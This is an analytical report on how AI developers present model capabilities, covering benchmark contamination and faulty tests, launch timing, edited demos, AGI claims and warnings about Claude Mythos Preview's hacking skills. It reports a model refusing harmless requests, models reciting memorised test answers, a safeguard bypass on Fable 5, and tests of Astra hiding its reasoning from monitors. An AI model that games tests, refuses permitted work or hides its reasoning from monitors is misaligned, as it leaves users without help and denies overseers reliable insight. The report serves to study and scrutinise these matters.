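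### Why OpenAI stopped reporting it

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning the test. One was faulty grading. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

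The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini recited details of both when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned both a setting that the instructions left out and the software version that introduced it.

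OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. It published examples of models recalling test material, which show that exposure happened, but it did not estimate how many points this recall added.

Later scores support its suspicion. If the 82 faulty tasks were all unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6 per cent. Yet Anthropic reported 95.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in June, according to R&D World, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have remembered the original repairs. It may also have used the rest of the code to work out what names the programmers were likely to choose, which is a real skill but not one the test was meant to measure.

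By then the test was also close to saturation. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5 per cent, two or three tasks ahead of Fable 5. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in a test this old lies in the few questions that are still difficult and that models haven't seen.

### The replacements

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test by the data company Scale AI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on it, compared with 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The tests differ greatly in difficulty. *SWE-Touch* gives the average repair in SWE-bench Pro as 361 lines, about 27 times as many as in SWE-bench Verified. The gap in scores therefore doesn't show that half of the model's apparent skill "was leakage", as Clauday concluded.

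OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the new test on 8 July, less than five months after making it. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 faulty tasks, and a separate panel of engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, as before, while others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two.

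OpenAI named no successor. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied the answer from a project's record of past changes. By November it had dropped DeepSWE too. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the index now combines FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a test of technical questions.

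### Did OpenAI drop the tests because it was losing?

OpenAI had a commercial reason to reject SWE-bench Pro, since its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64.6 per cent on the test and Claude Fable 5 had scored 80. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI launched Sol the day after announcing the rejection in July. Willison suggested that the gap in scores might explain the timing.

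The criticism can be right whatever the motive. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro weeks earlier for a fault it had found itself, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older test "Flawed". Replacing SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE did help OpenAI, though. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. The change raised its overall score from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. SWE-bench Pro may have underrated OpenAI's model or exposed a weakness that DeepSWE missed.

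How a company treats other faulty tests is some evidence of its motives. OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-5.5 still included Humanity's Last Exam, although FutureHouse had reported wrong answers in it long before and GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's models on it too. So OpenAI didn't drop every test it was losing, or every test with known faults. Anthropic was still reporting both SWE-bench tests in June, when it led on both.

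Outsiders can check whether a fault in a test is real, but not whether the company would have looked for it if its own model had been ahead. A developer could reduce doubt about its motives by announcing in advance what share of faulty tasks would make it abandon a test, and applying that limit to every test it reports.

### One right answer or sixteen

Even a sound test can give too favourable an impression if it records only one attempt at each question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks were grouped into 136 sets of four close variants. The researchers ran every task six times and calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

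The top five models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the tasks correctly on one attempt, but averaged 86 per cent on a stricter measure that required all 16 answers to be right. The stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused some harmless requests.

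Astra scored 97.8 per cent on single attempts and 92.4 per cent when it had to answer correctly 16 times in a row. If its errors were scattered at random, the second figure would be only 70 per cent. It was higher because the errors were concentrated in a few tasks, which Astra tended to get wrong every time. A business can handle that pattern more easily than random failure, provided it can find out which tasks not to give the model.

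These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Volunteers or paid raters got 90.8 per cent right when they tried one variant from each group, once and without tools. Nobody measured how they would do over 16 attempts.

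### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is much closer to ordinary employment. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at launch. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

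Memorised answers to coding tests could not have produced that rise. Developers may well have trained their models on similar projects, but practising for this test is close to learning the job. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on almost six projects in ten, so a client would need to check its work.

The index also separates models whose scores are close elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21 per cent of the projects to a professional standard, roughly half of Fable 5.2's share. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, they were only seven and eight points behind Fable 5.2.

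## Launch timing, demonstrations and claims about general intelligence

Companies also choose when to launch a model, what to show it doing and how to describe it. Outsiders can often re-run a benchmark, but they have no similar check on a launch date, an edited video or a phrase like "the AGI era".

### Launches that fall close together

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called them "dueling models". Rivals' launches have often come close together:

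| Date | Launches |
|---|---|
| 13 and 14 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, then Google's Gemini announcements at its developer conference |
| 11 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0, during a 12-day series of OpenAI announcements |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models |
| 18 and 24 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3, then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
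| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in the same week as launches by Anthropic, Meta and Google |

S&P Global (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of launches, with GPT-5.2 following in December. But a list like this is weak evidence because it includes only launches that came close together. A fairer test would count the close pairs in a complete list of launches and compare that with the number expected if the dates were random.

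*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a paper about research methods, lists launch dates for 20 general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI over the 294 days between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026. They form 148 pairs from different companies. Two random dates in that period would fall within seven days of each other about 5 per cent of the time, so chance would produce about 7.5 pairs that close, and the list has eight. For launches no more than a day apart, chance would produce 1.5 pairs, and the list has one.

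On this evidence, rivals' launches cluster no more than random dates would. But the list is short and would have needed about 13 close pairs to stand out from chance, so it could easily miss a moderate tendency to launch near rivals.

It also omits coding models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, and so misses the two rival launches that were closest together in the period. A same-day launch isn't very surprising. All 20 dates are weekdays, and if companies picked weekdays at random, there would be about a one in two chance of rivals launching on the same day at least once in those ten months. Launches minutes apart look more deliberate. If two companies each chose a random moment in the same eight-hour working day, they would launch within 15 minutes of each other about 6 per cent of the time, or more often if both favoured the same hour.

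A larger dataset does show bunching. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Models in the top quarter for capability arrived at an average rate of 0.54 a week, but in only 24 per cent of weeks. If they had arrived at random at that rate, 42 per cent of weeks would have had at least one (1 − e^(−0.54)). However, each model counts separately, so a company that launches a large model and a cheaper one together creates a bunch by itself.

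Holidays can also cause launches to cluster. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, when people in China spend more time online. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all launched models. The longest gap in the list of 20 fell over the winter holidays. Companies that avoid the same quiet weeks will launch closer together even if they aren't reacting to one another.

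A company may not gain by launching on the same day as a rival. *Racing to Release* (2026) examines modified versions of open models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Versions released soon after the original model got more likes, while those released in a crowded period got fewer. If big commercial launches work the same way, a company should try to launch first. Launching on the same day would reduce the attention both companies get, which might suit the one with less to announce. However, likes from hobbyists are a poor proxy for sales.

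AI companies release models so often that almost any launch date will look like a response to a competitor. Zhang and colleagues found that each of four leading models faced a new rival of comparable or greater ability more than once every two weeks.

### Edited demonstrations

When Google introduced Gemini in December 2023, it released a video in which the model seemed to watch a person draw a duck and play rock, paper, scissors, and to talk with them as they did it. Google had actually given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts, including a hint that the hand gestures were part of a game. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that it had used still images and typed prompts. Google said that the answers were real and that it had made the video to inspire developers. The video still gave the false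 impression that the model could follow live events and talk about them without delay.

A live demonstration is harder to fake than a recorded one, but even an honest demonstration can mislead people about what they can buy. In May 2024 OpenAI staff held a spoken conversation with GPT-4o during a live broadcast, but most paying customers had to wait until September for that voice mode.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with several videos. In one, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* describes another in which Astra turned a yellow circle into a 3D game within minutes in response to voice commands.

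OpenAI disclosed more than Google had. In a footnote to the announcement, it said that the clips are "edited excerpts" and that the times given are the actual run times. But clips of successful work leave out the waiting and the failures. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished work.

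Viewers also can't tell how many attempts a company made before it got a good one. Showing only the successes can hide a high failure rate, as can benchmark scores that allow several attempts. There is no evidence that OpenAI showed only its successes, but it could have removed the doubt by publishing the success rate on each demonstrated task.

### OpenAI's claim to lead every rival

OpenAI announced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, notes that the Financial Times saw the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic before OpenAI's planned stock market listing.

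OpenAI's own table supports only part of the claim. In the 27 rows that include a score for at least one Anthropic or Google model, Astra came first in 21, tied in one and trailed in five. It led clearly in computer use and cybersecurity. But it ranked fourth out of six on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scoring 61.2, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and Claude Fable 5 (62.1). No single index defines intelligence, but this one is the broadest measure in the table.

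"Aligned" means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. There was less evidence that Astra was ahead of its rivals on alignment. Only one of the table's six alignment rows included a competitor's score, and that row came from OpenAI's own test of safety in computer use. Astra had the lowest rate of bad outcomes in that test, at 2.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.

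In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI watches for misconduct partly by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It said Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. It added that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

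Stan's article said OpenAI had admitted that Astra "sometimes tries to evade oversight". That goes further than OpenAI's text, which describes only what the model could do when told to evade monitoring. In another test, Astra never tried to get round a refusal by OpenAI's automatic reviewer, even when OpenAI had deliberately made the reviewer easy to evade. Still, the loss of visibility makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters the company would need stronger ways to monitor such models.

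### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Scientists began using the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) widely in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they felt their field had become too narrow, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. The term has since become a regular part of launches. Ynetnews' *Closer than ever* reported that some commentators declared the birth of AGI when OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, before the public could use it. The article also called AGI "superintelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything.

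AI companies don't always encourage speculation about their models. In January 2025, OpenAI employees' teasers led some fans to conclude that the company had built AGI. Altman replied that it had not, and told them to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026, fans were using numerology to guess Astra's release date after an OpenAI employee posted about another product, according to *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (Axios, 2026).

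At the press briefing for Astra, Greg Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." The written announcement made no such claim, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, made clear that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. But Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company thought Astra probably marked AGI's arrival. OpenAI therefore got a headline about AGI without having to defend the claim as its official position.

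Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted by the technology blogger Siegler. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had given the term legal consequences, and without them an executive can use it with much less risk.

### Why the AGI claim is hard to refute

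OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere, it has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". The AI Now Institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

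Most of these definitions lead to something that people could check, at least in part:

| Definition | Relevant evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most valuable work | Remote Labor Index | Astra matched a professional on about 21% of projects |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Astra scored 62.7% |
| $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's accounts | OpenAI loses money |
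| Generally smarter than people | No agreed test | Unknown |

Astra falls short on each of the first three rows. The Remote Labor Index covers only freelance projects done on a computer, but a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should successfully complete more than a fifth of them.

ARC-AGI-3 gives the best evidence in Astra's favour, because an outside organisation, ARC Prize, ran it. ARC Prize had first tested about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels when run with OpenAI's settings, which let the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure and called the result "a material milestone".

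ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, and had stated when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra fell well short. OpenAI's announcement quoted a member of ARC Prize on "human parity" but left out the organisation's statement about AGI.

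None of this refutes Brockman, because he didn't commit to a definition of AGI. He described a personal belief and predicted that people would look back and place the start of AGI at "about this model", which nobody can check for years. According to Fortune (2026), he thought computer use could mark the start of the AGI era, though Anthropic had offered a test version of that feature in 2024.

Critics can also choose a definition that suits them. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He was probably right, since Kelly and colleagues later found that even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly failed a few tasks that most people find easy. But a system could fail at those and still outperform people at most paid work, which is all OpenAI's charter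 requires of AGI. Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test of AGI, because generality involves so many abilities.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticized Huang's post for sounding like marketing, and Marcus for moving to stricter requirements after helping to write one definition of AGI. Forrester concluded that AGI, as it defines the term, had arrived.

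Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also said it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with the description but thought the term mattered to OpenAI because the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. This is Walsh's view of OpenAI's motives, and Brockman may simply have believed what he said.

### Two claims about Erdős problems

Mathematical claims are much easier to check. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

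Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed, which was useful but not new mathematics. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, mocked OpenAI. Weil deleted the post. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in existing papers, but said searching the literature was hard and valuable work.

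Bloom, who had no competing model to sell, corrected OpenAI's mistake. Rivals drew more attention to the correction and made the mistake more damaging to the company. They played a larger role in the earlier dispute over xAI's Grok 3 chart, in which OpenAI employees pointed out the missing score.

Seven months later OpenAI made a bolder claim, and it was true. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. With a spacing of one fifth, it has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5² means that points three steps one way and four the other are also one unit away. Well-chosen finer grids give each point even more such neighbours, but the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*.

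Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. Disproving this meant finding a fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of points with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model did this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The mathematicians could check every step of the proof without trusting OpenAI. The choice of problem also protected the company from repeating its October mistake. Specialists had worked on the unit distance problem for 80 years and would almost certainly have known of an earlier solution, while a minor problem may already have been solved in a paper few people have read.

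OpenAI took similar care with a result in the Astra announcement. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that figure to 240. Astra helped to reduce it to 186. OpenAI published the proof and credited Stadlmann.

Competitors are useful critics when a false claim would put them at a disadvantage, but they have less reason to object to a claim that benefits the whole industry. For example, news that AGI has arrived may help every AI company raise money. The objections to Brockman's remark in Information Age came from academics.

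## Warnings about dangerous models as evidence of capability

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. In most industries, a danger warning does not help sales. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

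Unlike a fire hazard in a truck, the ability to break into computers is probably a sign of a better product, because a model that can do it is likely to be a better programmer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which customers pay for.

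Other warnings, such as admissions that a model invents facts or misreads pictures, give nobody a reason to buy it. If companies used warnings mainly as advertising, they would emphasize dangers that suggest a powerful model and say little about embarrassing flaws.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published samples of its writing, including a news story about unicorns in the Andes. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. OpenAI at first released only a version less than a tenth that size, saying it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

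Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the results. In August two young researchers from Brown University released a model of the same size, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing to train.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped prevent misuse, or the model may never have been very dangerous. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public. Releasing the full model therefore added little risk of convincing fake news.

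GPT-2 was also much less intelligent than the phrase "too dangerous to release" might suggest. Gary Marcus showed in early 2020 that it wrote fluently but lost track of simple quantities, such as how many objects remained after someone took a few away. A model can be good enough at one harmful task to justify a warning and still be bad at most others.

Dario Amodei, one of the authors of the GPT-2 paper, later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive.

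### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos that posed security risks. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free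 use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

The announcement also promoted the model to customers. It included a chart of coding benchmarks and said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet developed on a variety of them. It also said that once their credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote. The $100 million in credits was valued at Anthropic's own prices, so providing them probably cost Anthropic less.

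None of this means the restriction is a pretence. Willison accepted Anthropic's reasoning on the day of the launch in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine separate flaws into a complete attack.

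### The evidence that came with the warning

Anthropic published much more evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. One of the flaws was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The system compared two 32-bit numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. If the numbers are about 2³¹ apart, the subtraction overflows and gives the wrong sign. An attacker could therefore crash the machine by sending a number that the system judged to be both below one limit and above another, which should be impossible. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems. OpenBSD's developers have fixed this flaw, so anyone can examine it.

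Outsiders could check very few of the other findings, because more than 99 per cent were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published hashes of some of the unpublished reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Even a small change to the document produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the code. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same report in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even real.

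Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports of flaws. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic estimated that if this rate held for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic sent the contractors the most serious reports first, so the 198 were not a random sample, and the model may have been less accurate about the others.

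The most striking comparison used an older version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in it into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But the test left out some of Firefox's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in only 4.4 per cent of attempts, according to its system card. The advance over Opus 4.6 is real, but the 181 successes are weak evidence of how often the model could break into a fully protected browser.

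### What outsiders found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. It reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73 per cent of its expert-level security tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The Institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

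The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise Mythos Preview for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say how the model would perform against good defences.

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on each skill separately. On about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

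The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is mixed. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above in May. But they had also begun to spend far more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE showed small open models the relevant pieces of code, and the models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. That is easier than finding them in a whole project. A better test came from curl, a widely used program that its developers had already checked with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

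Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", although it was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded about the model's ability to exploit flaws, but less clearly so about its ability to find them.

### "Fear-based marketing"

In an interview, Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing." *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the remark to introduce a formal model of how a warning can prompt a competitor to speed up.

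Altman had an obvious reason to play down a rival's model. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2, and since February it had run a programme giving vetted users access to stronger cybersecurity tools. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded this programme shortly after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI evidently agreed that some of these abilities needed restricting. Altman's phrase describes how Anthropic presented the danger, so it could be fair even if the danger was real.

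Anthropic's general release of a related model made the warning look less serious. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop". A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, also noted that Anthropic had at first considered such a model too dangerous to release.

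Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so releasing Fable 5 with safety filters and keeping Mythos 5 to selected users did not exactly reverse its position. But Anthropic can hardly have developed highly robust safeguards in one week. Either the statement of 2 June was out of date when Anthropic published it, or the company settled for weaker safeguards than it had described.

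Within days of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which now had a reason to play down the danger, said the problem was "relatively simple" and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the same capability, in a statement quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. This is consistent with the April warning if the bypass unlocked only a small part of what the model could do. Even so, Anthropic had stressed its model's lead when that supported a launch, and shifted to describing the exposed ability as common when the government threatened its sales.

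Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. The restriction began as an emergency measure but is now a regular part of how Anthropic sells its models, and the company has since kept two versions of each new one. On 1 September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

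### The case that warnings are sales pitches

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets in 2021 were academics and journalists who took companies' boasts at face value and described them as threats. For example, a critic who warns that a social network can control its users' minds accepts the claim that the company makes to its advertisers.

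Richard Seymour applied the idea to AI companies in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

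Seymour doesn't accuse either of them of lying. He thinks the people at these companies have persuaded themselves that careful developers must build dangerous AI before careless ones do. On this view, the greater the danger, the more important it is that the careful company stays ahead, and the more money it needs. A sincere warning then becomes a reason to invest in the company that issued it. The Project Glasswing announcement uses similar reasoning when it cites the model's hacking skills as a reason to keep American and allied AI well ahead of everyone else's.

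Serazio makes a similar argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), published in the business magazine Fortune. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik adds that a company can seem uniquely honest by admitting its model is dangerous, so that people stop asking for outside proof of its safety claims. Malik thought the proof for Mythos would not survive scrutiny. The British tests suggest he was wrong about Mythos's hacking ability, though they did not cover whether Anthropic can be trusted with it.

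Other critics suspect that the companies want regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI could afford strict rules that could ruin smaller competitors. Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Elon Musk called the alarm over Coxon's resignation a "psy op" that had been prepared for a long time. Musk was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had found that activists quickly spread Coxon's posts and that some of their funders were also investors in Anthropic. The links are real, but activists who fear AI would have shared the posts anyway. Musk also owns a competing AI company and warned of extinction himself when he was backing OpenAI.

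### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all these stories "clearly false". He points first to experts with nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, share the concern. Others have given up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

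The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear of AI. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because a company can also use a widely shared fear to sell its products. The survey also had no questions about particular models. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent risk from AI in general might still have thought Mythos Preview safe to release.

Alexander's evidence is stronger on Amodei's motive. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worked mainly on safety and said publicly that he hoped AI developers would cooperate. He can't have adopted these views to help Anthropic's stock market listing.

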